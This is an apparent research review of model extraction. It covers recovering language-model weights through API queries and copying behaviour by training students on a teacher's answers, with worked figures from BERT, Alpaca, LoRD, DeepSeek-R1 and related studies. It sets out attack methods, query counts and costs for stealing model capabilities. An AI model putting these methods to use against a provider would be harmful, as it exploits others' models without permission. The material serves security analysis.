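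*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which is about reading weights from a chip's power consumption, rules out the query-only attacks for its own image networks because the networks are too large and use 16-bit numbers. Measuring a chip's power consumption or radio emissions can supply information that the outputs don't, but an API customer isn't close enough to the chip to take those measurements.

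The work closest to language models attacks one component of a transformer in isolation. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers weights from the block that follows attention when that block uses GELU or SiLU, the smooth functions found in real transformers. These functions have no kinks, so the attack uses the output's curvature. It assumes the extractor can feed any vector into the block and read its raw output. An API customer can do neither, because other layers lie on both sides of the block.

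*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries can reveal the weights used in attention in a simplified setting, but its authors expect no immediate implications. Transformers run several attention steps, or heads, in parallel. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), an earlier result for several heads required their parameters to lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and an extension to a one-layer transformer assumed that a method for learning the ReLU block already existed. A commercial model has dozens of layers, and the extractor can reach each one only through the others.

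### Patterns across whole passages

Other work looks for a simpler description of the transformer's behaviour instead of recovering its weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds a much larger table of logits than the one used to find h. Each row is an opening passage, and each column pairs a possible continuation with one candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the logit of that token given the opening and the continuation. The narrow final layer limits only the logits at a single next token, so it gives no reason to expect a simple pattern across this table.

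The researchers found that in open models from several developers, the table's singular values fall roughly as i^−α, where i is the position in the list and α is usually slightly above ½ (0.536 for the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-7b). When α is above ½, a fixed number of directions describes the table to a given accuracy, however many openings and continuations someone adds, whereas below ½ the number needed grows with the table. An untrained copy of a smaller OLMo model had an α of only 0.374, so the pattern comes from training.

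If a model followed the pattern exactly, a simple machine could reproduce it. The machine keeps a list of d numbers, multiplies it by a different d × d table for each token it reads, and uses one more table to turn the result into logits. Every step before the final softmax is linear, so the machine lacks the obstacle that protects a transformer's inner layers. Golowich and colleagues prove that an extractor who can obtain logits could learn such a machine with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

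Real models follow the pattern only approximately. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same three researchers extend the proof to approximate cases, but it requires the error to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. In the 1-billion-weight model they measured, the error fell much more slowly, roughly as 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many directions.

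They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. With d = 4,000, the resulting machine wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". For a vocabulary of 100,000, the machine's tables would hold 100,000 × 4,000² = 1.6 trillion numbers if written out in full, more than most language models contain. The method also needs the complete list of logits for every query. Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support this, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model that returned complete lists. The method would produce an imitation of the model's behaviour, with none of the transformer's weights.

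### How much computation all the weights would take

No method can extract a model's weights faster than its answers reveal information about them. Daniel Paleka, who helped develop the attack on the final layer, used this limit to estimate the computation needed to extract a whole model. He was replying to KhromeM, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong who doubted that anyone could learn a model's weights by talking to it.

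A model with N weights of 16 bits each contains 16N bits. If each forward pass reveals R bits about the weights, the extractor needs at least 16N/R passes. Each pass takes about 2N FLOP, so the total is

(16N / R) × 2N = 32N² / R

Training takes 6ND FLOP. A compute-optimal model is trained on 20 tokens per weight (D = 20N), so its training takes 120N² FLOP. At R = 1, extracting the weights takes at least 32/120, or about 27%, of the training compute, which is why Paleka considers extraction and training comparable for compute-optimal models. Overtraining lowers this share, as it does for a student trained on answers. The table assumes R = 1 and, for Llama 3.1 8B, 15 trillion training tokens.

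| Model | Tokens per weight | Training, FLOP | Minimum for all weights, FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 20 | 5.9×10²³ | 1.6×10²³ | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 5.2×10²⁴ | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,900 | 7.2×10²³ | 2.0×10²¹ | 0.3% |

These numbers are a lower bound, and no known algorithm comes near it for a whole language model. The formula counts only the forward passes that produce the answers and leaves out calculating the weights from them, which could take far more computation. It also assumes that every answer gives the extractor R new bits.

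The value of R is uncertain. A single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, and it usually carries much less, because an extractor learns little from a token that was easy to predict. As the copy improves, more of the answers become predictable and R falls. If the model also generates text that the customer never sees, each visible token takes many passes, which raises the cost. Log-probabilities raise R. The final layer of ada holds about 50 million weights, and the attack needed fewer than 20 million queries, so each query yielded around 40 bits of W. The extractor therefore had an efficient way to use the information for that layer, but it has no such method for the other layers, and more queries would not provide one.

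Prior knowledge lowers the minimum. Models often work nearly as well with 4 bits per weight as with 16, so an extractor who accepts that precision has only a quarter as much to learn. There is even less to learn if the provider built on a public base model and the extractor already has some of the weights. Paleka notes that someone who wants an equally capable model, but doesn't need the exact weights, also has less to learn.

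At R = 1, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 trillion forward passes. A busy model may well perform that many in ordinary use, but a single customer paying $10 per million output tokens would spend $65 million on them, more than the estimated $53 million cost of renting the chips for the original training run. An algorithm that reached the minimum would still take about 160 times as much computation as generating 10 billion tokens of the model's answers and training a same-sized student on them.

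## Copying behaviour by training on a model's answers

An extractor who cannot recover the weights can still train a student on the teacher's answers. Researchers have used this method to copy sentence classifiers, chat assistants and models that solve competition mathematics. In nearly every successful case, the student started from a base model that somebody else had pre-trained.

### Why answers teach more per token than ordinary text

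An extractor can ask only about the task that the student needs to learn, then check the answers and discard the bad ones. Most web text, by contrast, has little to do with any one task, and some of it is wrong. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

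The answers contain the working as well as the result. A student model trained only on the final answer to a hard problem, such as "12", has just one or two tokens to learn from. DeepSeek's training answers to mathematics problems average about 6,100 tokens, and the student is trained to predict each one. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions are not always the best training data, because they often leave out the steps where the solver reflects and checks.

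Access to the teacher's probabilities adds a ranking of the tokens that the teacher could have produced instead.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

In text-level distillation, the student learns to predict the tokens that the teacher produced. If x is the question, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer and q is the student's probability, the loss is

L_text = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

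This is the usual pre-training loss, applied to the teacher's answers. In probability-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities at each position. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the loss at one position is

L_prob = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too", only three tokens can follow, and the teacher outputs "hot". Each training step moves the student's logit for each token in proportion to the difference between that token's target and the student's probability for it. If the student trains on the teacher's text, the target is 1 for "hot" and 0 for the other two tokens, and if it trains on the teacher's probabilities, each token's target is the probability the teacher gives it.

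| Next token | Teacher | Student | Change from text | Change from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

With natural logarithms, the text-level loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and it reaches zero only if the student gives "hot" a probability of 1. The probability-level loss is −(0.6 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.4) ≈ 1.20. Its minimum is 0.90, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The teacher gives "salty" three times the probability that the student does, so training on the probabilities makes the student more likely to say "salty", whereas training on the text makes it less likely.

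If the teacher completed the same sentence many times, "salty" would appear in 30% of the completions, and the average change from training on the text would equal the change from training on the probabilities. A single list of probabilities gives that 30% exactly, while estimating it from text with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 84 completions for just one position in one sentence.

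However, closed models rarely return complete lists of probabilities. Probability-level training also requires the student to divide text into the same tokens as the teacher, unless the builder finds a way to match the two vocabularies. Text-level training works without complete lists or matching tokens.

### Copying BERT with nonsense questions

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) ran the first thorough test on modern language models in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Their targets were versions of BERT-large, a 24-layer model whose pre-trained weights Google had published. For each task, they added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on examples labelled by people. Then, acting as the extractor, they downloaded the same public BERT and fine-tuned it on the target's answers to their questions, without using the original training examples.

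The four tasks were classifying a sentence as positive or negative (SST2), judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD), and answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ). In one set of experiments, the extractor's queries were random strings of words, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the sentiment model rated 77% negative. In the other set, the sentences and paragraphs came from Wikipedia, but the questions about them were jumbled words. For SQuAD, the researchers made each question by drawing words at random from the paragraph, putting a word like "what" in front and adding a question mark.

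The extractor sent as many queries as the original training set had examples, except in the last row of the table. SQuAD scores are F1, which measures how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated the costs from Google's prices for similar services.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Agreement of Wikipedia copy with target |
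|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The sentiment copy is nearly as accurate as its target. It still reached 89.6% with a tenth of the queries, which would cost about $6. The cheap BoolQ copy scored 66.8%, only 4.7 points above the 62.1% it would get by always giving the more common answer. On SQuAD, using ten times as many queries made of random words raised the copy's score from 79.1 to 85.8.

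Surprisingly, nonsense questions can be used to copy a model, even though much of its response to nonsense is an accident of its training. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models on the same data with different random seeds. The models' answers matched one another at 90.4 F1 on real test questions, but only 53.0 on the Wikipedia nonsense and 41.2 on random words. Questions on which the five agreed made much better training material than questions on which they differed, probably because agreement reflects the task more than the quirks of one model. People could not see what the models were responding to. When they were given nonsense questions on which all five models agreed, they gave the same answer as the models less than a quarter of the time.

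The copies were also almost as accurate without the target's probabilities. When the target returned only its top label, their accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. These tasks have only two or three possible labels, and the targets often gave one of them a probability above 98%, so the probabilities added little information. The result may not hold for models that generate text, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

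### The head start from a public base

Both the target and the copy started from public BERT. To test how much this mattered, the researchers first tried a copy without pre-training. They used QANet, a small question-answering network whose weights were random except for ready-made word vectors. QANet scored 79.5 on SQuAD when trained on the original questions with the target's answers, but 58.9 when trained on the Wikipedia nonsense questions, a drop of about 21 points. BERT's score fell by only 4.5 points with the same change. QANet had enough capacity to learn the task, but it lacked the knowledge of language needed to learn it from nonsense questions.

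Using exactly the same base as the target mattered much less. BERT also comes in a 12-layer version, BERT-base. A BERT-base copy scored 75.7% on MNLI when the target was also BERT-base and 72.5% when it was BERT-large. A BERT-large copy of the BERT-base target scored higher than either, at 76.3%. XLNet, a stronger public model with different pre-training, scored 89.2 on SQuAD when trained on the BERT target's answers, against 86.1 for a BERT copy. Krishna and colleagues conclude that an extractor should start from the most capable base available and treat a matching architecture as secondary. This conclusion applies to accuracy, and an extractor who wants to compute the target's remaining weights from a known encoder has much more reason to want the same base.

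Each copy therefore reproduced skill at one task. Google had already pre-trained BERT, so neither the original model's owner nor the extractor had to pay for that. The extractor also avoided writing and labelling the original examples, of which MNLI alone has nearly 400,000.

Nonsense queries can expose an attacker. The researchers trained a classifier on the target model's internal signals, and it distinguished nonsense queries from real ones about 99% of the time.

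### From labels to whole answers

An extractor can ask a model that writes text for almost anything, and each answer contains many tokens to learn from. The best-known early example is *Alpaca* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The team started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more, which gave them 52,000 pairs for less than $500, or about a cent each. They then fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B for three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Futurism quotes the team as saying this training cost less than $100.

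The Stanford team copied text-davinci-003's instruction-following behaviour, which a base model lacks. Meta had paid for the pre-training, and text-davinci-003 supplied the example answers that Stanford would otherwise have needed people to write. Hackster's article *Alpaca* reports that five members of the Stanford team compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and slightly preferred Alpaca's. This is weak evidence of equal ability, because there were few judges and they rated only answers to general instructions. Later tests of such imitations were much less favourable.

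### Getting more from each query

Alpaca was trained only on the text of its teacher's answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that this kind of training wastes queries, because a student that sees one answer per question tends to memorise that answer. Their method, LoRD, borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning normally requires a score for each answer, but LoRD derives a substitute from the teacher's reply.

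For each question, the student writes two answers of its own. LoRD then checks how training has changed the student's probability of producing each one. It treats the answer whose probability rose more, y⁺, as closer to the teacher's and the other, y⁻, as worse. If P is the student's current probability and y* is the teacher's answer, the core of the loss is

log(P(y⁻) / P(y⁺)) + clip(log(P(y⁻) / P(y*)))

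The first term makes the better of the student's answers more likely relative to the worse one. The second does the same for the teacher's answer, and the clip function limits this term's size so that no single example changes the student too much. If the better answer does not pass a threshold, the teacher's answer takes its place. LoRD saves queries by getting several comparisons from each one, but the extractor needs more computation because it has to run the student more often.

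Liang and colleagues used Llama3-8B as the student and GPT-3.5-turbo as the main teacher, with fewer than 100 queries in most experiments. The table shows two of their tests, each with 64 queries. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions.

| Model | PIQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (teacher) | 82.8% | 41.4% |
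| Llama3-8B before training | 62.2% | 39.1% |
| after text-level training | 76.0% | 38.1% |
| after probability-level training | 75.9% | 46.3% |
| after LoRD | 78.5% | 40.8% |

On PIQA, plain text-level training closed two thirds of the gap to the teacher, and LoRD closed nearly four fifths. Training on probabilities as well brought no improvement there, although GPT-3.5-turbo returned them for at most five candidate tokens. The TruthfulQA results are weak evidence about any of the methods, because the untrained student was already within about two points of the teacher and the text-level results varied by 17 points from run to run. On Czech-to-English translation, LoRD and text-level training scored almost the same.

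The headline reduction in queries also comes from PIQA, where LoRD reached its best score with about 87% fewer queries than text-level training. Liang and colleagues argue theoretically for a general reduction, but they assume that the extractor wants to cover every possible text, which nobody can do with either method. The PIQA experiment used at most about a thousand queries, so the saving in API fees was small. Needing fewer queries would matter more to an extractor with a strict query limit, if the reduction also held for larger jobs.

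Text-level training also made the student's ranking of likely tokens less like the teacher's, which matches the soup example. Liang and colleagues measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On new text, Llama scored 0.68 before training, 0.27 after text-level training and 0.64 after LoRD. The comparison covers only the top few tokens on sampled examples, but it suggests that a student can get better at the task while becoming less like its teacher in the choices that the text does not show.

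The students learned one narrow skill at a time, such as translating from one language or answering one kind of question. Meta had already pre-trained them, and the teacher's answers replaced examples collected for each task. When Liang and colleagues tried seven public OPT models as students, one with 30 billion weights still translated Russian worse than one with 1.3 billion translated German. According to the researchers, a student must have learned some Russian in pre-training before a teacher's answers can help it.

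They also describe their result as an 8-billion-weight model copying a 175-billion-weight one. Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension suggests that the teacher was smaller than that, so the size gap may have been much smaller than the paper assumes.

### Copying reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 shows what the method can do with long, worked answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained this teacher model. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for reaching the right final answer in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example conversations, a second round of fine-tuning on selected answers and another stage of reinforcement learning.

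DeepSeek then trained six student models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples. The students started from public Qwen and Llama models and were trained for two or three passes through the examples, without reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems with correct answers from an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, and some of them came from data DeepSeek had used for an earlier model.

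DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, one of the same base models, for over 10,000 steps to test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. The scores are percentages of correct answers on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
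|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The student scored higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test, and came within eight points of R1 on AIME. Training it probably also took less computation. The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. Two or three passes over them with a 32-billion-weight student take 1.7×10²¹ to 2.5×10²¹ FLOP. In the reinforcement-learning run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, over 5 million answers in total. If these were as long as the examples, writing them and training on them took about 7×10²¹ FLOP, around three or four times as much as training the student.

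Reinforcement learning is inefficient for a weak model because the model has to produce a correct answer before the reward can reinforce anything. DeepSeek had earlier tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which began repeating themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME. A student trained on worked answers doesn't have to search for correct ones because the teacher has already found them.

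The student therefore skipped the reinforcement-learning stage, which DeepSeek says cost $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes pre-training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, and preliminary experiments on other chips. An outsider buying 4.3 billion tokens at the earlier round price of $10 per million would pay $43,000, plus the cost of the wrong answers that the filter removes. Training the 32-billion-weight student would add about $2,300 to $3,400 at the chip rates used earlier. Buying the reasoning is cheaper than producing it, but the saving is far smaller than for pre-training, which the student's builder gets free with the public base.

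DeepSeek owned the teacher, but the students learned only from its text, so an outsider could do the same with any teacher that shows its full reasoning. The students acquired some abilities much more easily than others. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% against 9.3%) but did far worse on the science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and on LiveCodeBench (16.9% against 32.9%).

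A public base model may already have learned some behaviour from other companies' models before a copier sends any queries, because its pre-training data can include their answers. DeepSeek reports that the web pages it used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it did not add them on purpose.

### Fitting the lesson to the student

R1's students all learned from the same set of answers. Several methods from 2026 instead adapt the reasoning to the student. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's content but rewrites the reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Students trained this way scored 21 and 35 points higher than students trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen-Max, Alibaba's large model, but the answers differed as well as the style. With the questions and answers held fixed, students trained on the rewritten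 reasoning scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than those trained on the teacher's own, which better measures the effect of style.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) proposes a related method, REDIST, which starts from the student's own draft and repairs it. A frozen model matched to the student then selects between the original and the edited versions. Other methods listed in the paper leave the teacher's reasoning unchanged and select the examples that a given student can learn most from. In all of these methods, the student still learns to reason from worked examples, but the strongest teacher's raw answers are not always the best examples. An extractor who wants the best copy may therefore need extra computation to rewrite or sort the answers.

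## Where the savings from training on answers run out

RAND's claim that a copycat costs a fraction of the original depends on several assumptions, even though the cheap students described so far seem to support it. The student has to learn the teacher's abilities as well as its style. The teacher's answers have to stay better value than ordinary text, and the extractor has to save on data too. Someone else must have published a good base model to start from.

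### Sounding like ChatGPT

Alpaca and similar models persuaded many people in 2023 that open models had almost caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

The data was free, because ChatGPT's users had already posted it online. The team collected about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public comparison of ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They also made a much smaller and narrower set by starting from ten short factual questions with answers and having ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark about facts found in Wikipedia.

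About 70 crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts with those of an imitation trained on the broad set, without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The same training did not help on tests with known answers. The table gives scores on Natural Questions.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
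| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 narrow examples | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

Training on the narrow examples closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one, while training on the broad set widened it. Part of that widening may reflect a change in style rather than a loss of knowledge. The benchmark accepts only exact matches, so a chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right fact, and models trained on the narrow set learned to answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks. But their tests of general knowledge and programming also showed no improvement, however much of the broad set they used.

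The judges were responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. One imitation compared two learning algorithms in ChatGPT's layout and confident tone but got everything wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, and the team had left out programming questions because they could not assess them reliably.

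Copying ChatGPT's style still has some value. The imitation models wrote less toxic text because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does, so a company with a strong base model could copy this behaviour instead of paying people to write examples of it.

The researchers attribute this to ChatGPT having learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and to the imitation data being only about a thousandth of the size of the pre-training data. Fine-tuning on that scale mostly teaches a model to express what it learned in pre-training. It may even do harm, because training a model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it to guess.

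Later students, including DeepSeek's R1 students, learned much more than style. The R1 students trained on nearly 30 times as many tokens as Gudibande's largest set contained. In *ChartVerse* (2026), a student with 8 billion weights learned to reason about charts and outperformed its 30-billion-weight teacher. A teacher with 235 billion weights then produced a better student from 100,000 examples than the smaller teacher had from 600,000. The researchers credit the stronger teacher, but they also chose those 100,000 examples for quality, which may explain some of the gain.

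These results are consistent with the failure of 2023 because a method of reasoning applies to many problems, whereas learning one actor's birthplace doesn't help a model say where another was born. A base model trained on a lot of mathematics can learn to use it better from worked solutions. It can't learn facts that are in neither its pre-training data nor the answers. The claim that imitation copies only style is therefore out of date, but a small set of answers is still a poor way to transfer broad knowledge.

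### Where ordinary text catches up

Gudibande and colleagues thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would take a set of answers much closer in size to the pre-training data. With that much training, ordinary text might teach the student just as well. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, mostly the work of researchers at Apple, covers this case for students that start from random weights and learn from the teacher's full probabilities. The researchers trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the results. For a student with n weights that trains on T tokens, it is

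L_student = L_teacher + M · (A/n^α + B/T^β)^γ

M = L_teacher^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_teacher / (d · L_alone))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Each L is a loss on ordinary text, so lower is better. L_alone is the loss the same student would reach by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. As in the Chinchilla formula, the part in round brackets shrinks as the student and its training text grow. The teacher's size and training length matter only through L_teacher, so a large teacher and a small one with the same loss are equally good to learn from. The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1%.

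With unlimited weights and text, the student's loss falls to the teacher's and stops there. Ordinary training can keep lowering the loss until the student's size limits it. The researchers found that if the teacher already exists, distillation produces the better student for a while, but ordinary training always catches up. This takes longer for larger students. If someone has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better from the start.

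An extractor is in the favourable position because the owner has already trained the teacher. The researchers chart the crossover for students with 1 billion to 30 billion weights on a scale from 250 billion to 16 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens of answers would probably fall well short of it. But producing those answers takes computation, about 17 times as much as training on them in the earlier example of an 8-billion-weight student and a 405-billion-weight teacher. Someone whose computing budget had to cover both could therefore train the student on only about an eighteenth as much text as with ordinary training.

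The Apple team expected its findings to apply to students that see only text, as an extractor's students usually do, but did not test this. Wang and Renda (2026) studied a case closer to that one in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They had a language model rewrite documents, trained students on mixtures of originals and rewrites, and counted the computation spent on rewriting. One student predicted several kinds of web text better than the model that did the rewriting, with a tenth of that model's training compute. Students with up to 3 billion weights also improved when a model of their own size rewrote their training data.

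A student that also learns from real documents can therefore surpass its teacher. But the rewrites take most of their content from those documents, so the experiment is better evidence about preparing data than about copying what a closed model knows.

The saving also seems modest. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times faster. That would help a company that pre-trains its own models, but it is much smaller than the 3,600-fold difference that a public base model made in the Qwen3-8B example.

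### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In the Apple formula, a better teacher lowers L_teacher but raises M, because it is harder for the student to match. If the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.3 while the rest of the formula rises from 0.14 to 0.27, the student's loss rises from 2.54 to 2.57. Researchers call this effect, where a better teacher produces a worse student, the capacity gap.

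The Apple team also proves that the effect can occur in a simple mathematical model. In a small case of that model, the correct answer is the list (3, 4, 12), no model can produce a list whose length as a vector exceeds 5, and the student can fill in only the first two entries.

| | Teacher's best answer | Teacher's error | Student's copy | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with two entries | (3, 4, 0) | 12 | (3, 4, 0) | 12 |
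| Teacher with three entries | (1.15, 1.54, 4.62) | 8 | (1.15, 1.54, 0) | 12.4 |

The more capable teacher makes a smaller error because it puts most of its limited length into the large third entry. The student can't copy that entry, and learns worse values for the two it could have got right.

In the language model experiments, the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's always grew as the teacher improved. The problem depends on training as well as size. In experiments with small networks on an artificial task, giving the teacher more training data could make a fixed student worse.

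Other researchers have found similar limits in pre-training. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work by Lu and Liu in which small or undertrained teachers helped larger students, while stronger teachers stopped adding to the gains or reversed them. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that synthetic text eventually stops improving as the model that writes it becomes more capable. In *ChartVerse*, the larger teacher still helped, so that teacher had not reached the limit on that task. An extractor with a small student may gain little from the best closed model, but these results don't show which teacher would be too strong for a given student.

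### Who supplies the questions

An extractor needs inputs to send to the target. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat of extraction by giving the extractor data much like the target's own. They tested picture and text classifiers, including ones for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and MNLI, the sentence-comparison task from the BERT experiments. In one experiment, the extractor had a random part of the target's training inputs and used the target to label them.

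| Share of training inputs held | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Target model | 95.5% | 83.6% |

Extra queries from other sources mainly helped extractors who had little relevant data. On CIFAR-10, they improved the copy's performance by up to 50% for an extractor with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one with half of them. Altering the target models to give consistent but false answers to unfamiliar inputs removed much of the benefit of the extra queries, though the effect was weaker for some text queries that resembled the real task.

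Training on the target's answers also worked no better than training on ordinary labels. Copies learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy whether they were trained on the target's full probabilities, its top label alone or the correct labels from the original dataset. An extractor who already had the right pictures was in effect buying labels, which other suppliers also sell.

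At Amazon's price of four cents each, labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost $2,400. An extraction method that needs no real pictures takes 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Shafran and colleagues calculate that an extractor who needs only 3,000 of the original pictures could pay up to 80 cents per label without exceeding that total. This comparison favors extraction, because even with 10% of the training pictures, a copy reached only 79% accuracy.

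The conclusion is weaker for models that write text. A crowd worker can label a picture for a few cents, but a worked solution to a competition problem would cost far more to commission. The teacher can also write the questions, as ChatGPT did when it turned ten examples into 6,000. But someone still has to know which questions to request. Those 6,000 examples helped with factual questions, whereas a set of general examples more than ten times as large did not.

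A public base model can partly make up for a lack of data like the target's. Oliynyk and colleagues call pre-trained models an overlooked advantage for extractors, because their training data may resemble the target's. This may be one reason the BERT copies could learn from nonsense questions. In such cases, the extractor needs less data partly because other people already collected the base model's training text.

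### How good a base anyone can download

A student built on a better base model starts with more ability and can also make better use of the answers it trains on. Gudibande and colleagues got steady gains from larger base models but little from more answers. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, larger students gained more from the same synthetic text.

The best downloadable models are now fairly close to the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its previous estimate. It scored models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best downloadable model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

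The four-month estimate is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up when the two scores are too close to separate. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The 8-point gap is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

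Other measurements give a similar range. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, puts the lag on the same index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1. It criticizes such tests for using simple set-ups for programming tasks instead of the coding tools that models train with. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

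With a lag this short, an extractor can get most of the ability it wants by downloading an open model, and the rest by waiting. If the lag stayed at four months, an extractor that spent three months collecting answers and training a student would be about one month ahead of someone who waited for the next open model. The lead would be longer for skills where open models are further behind.

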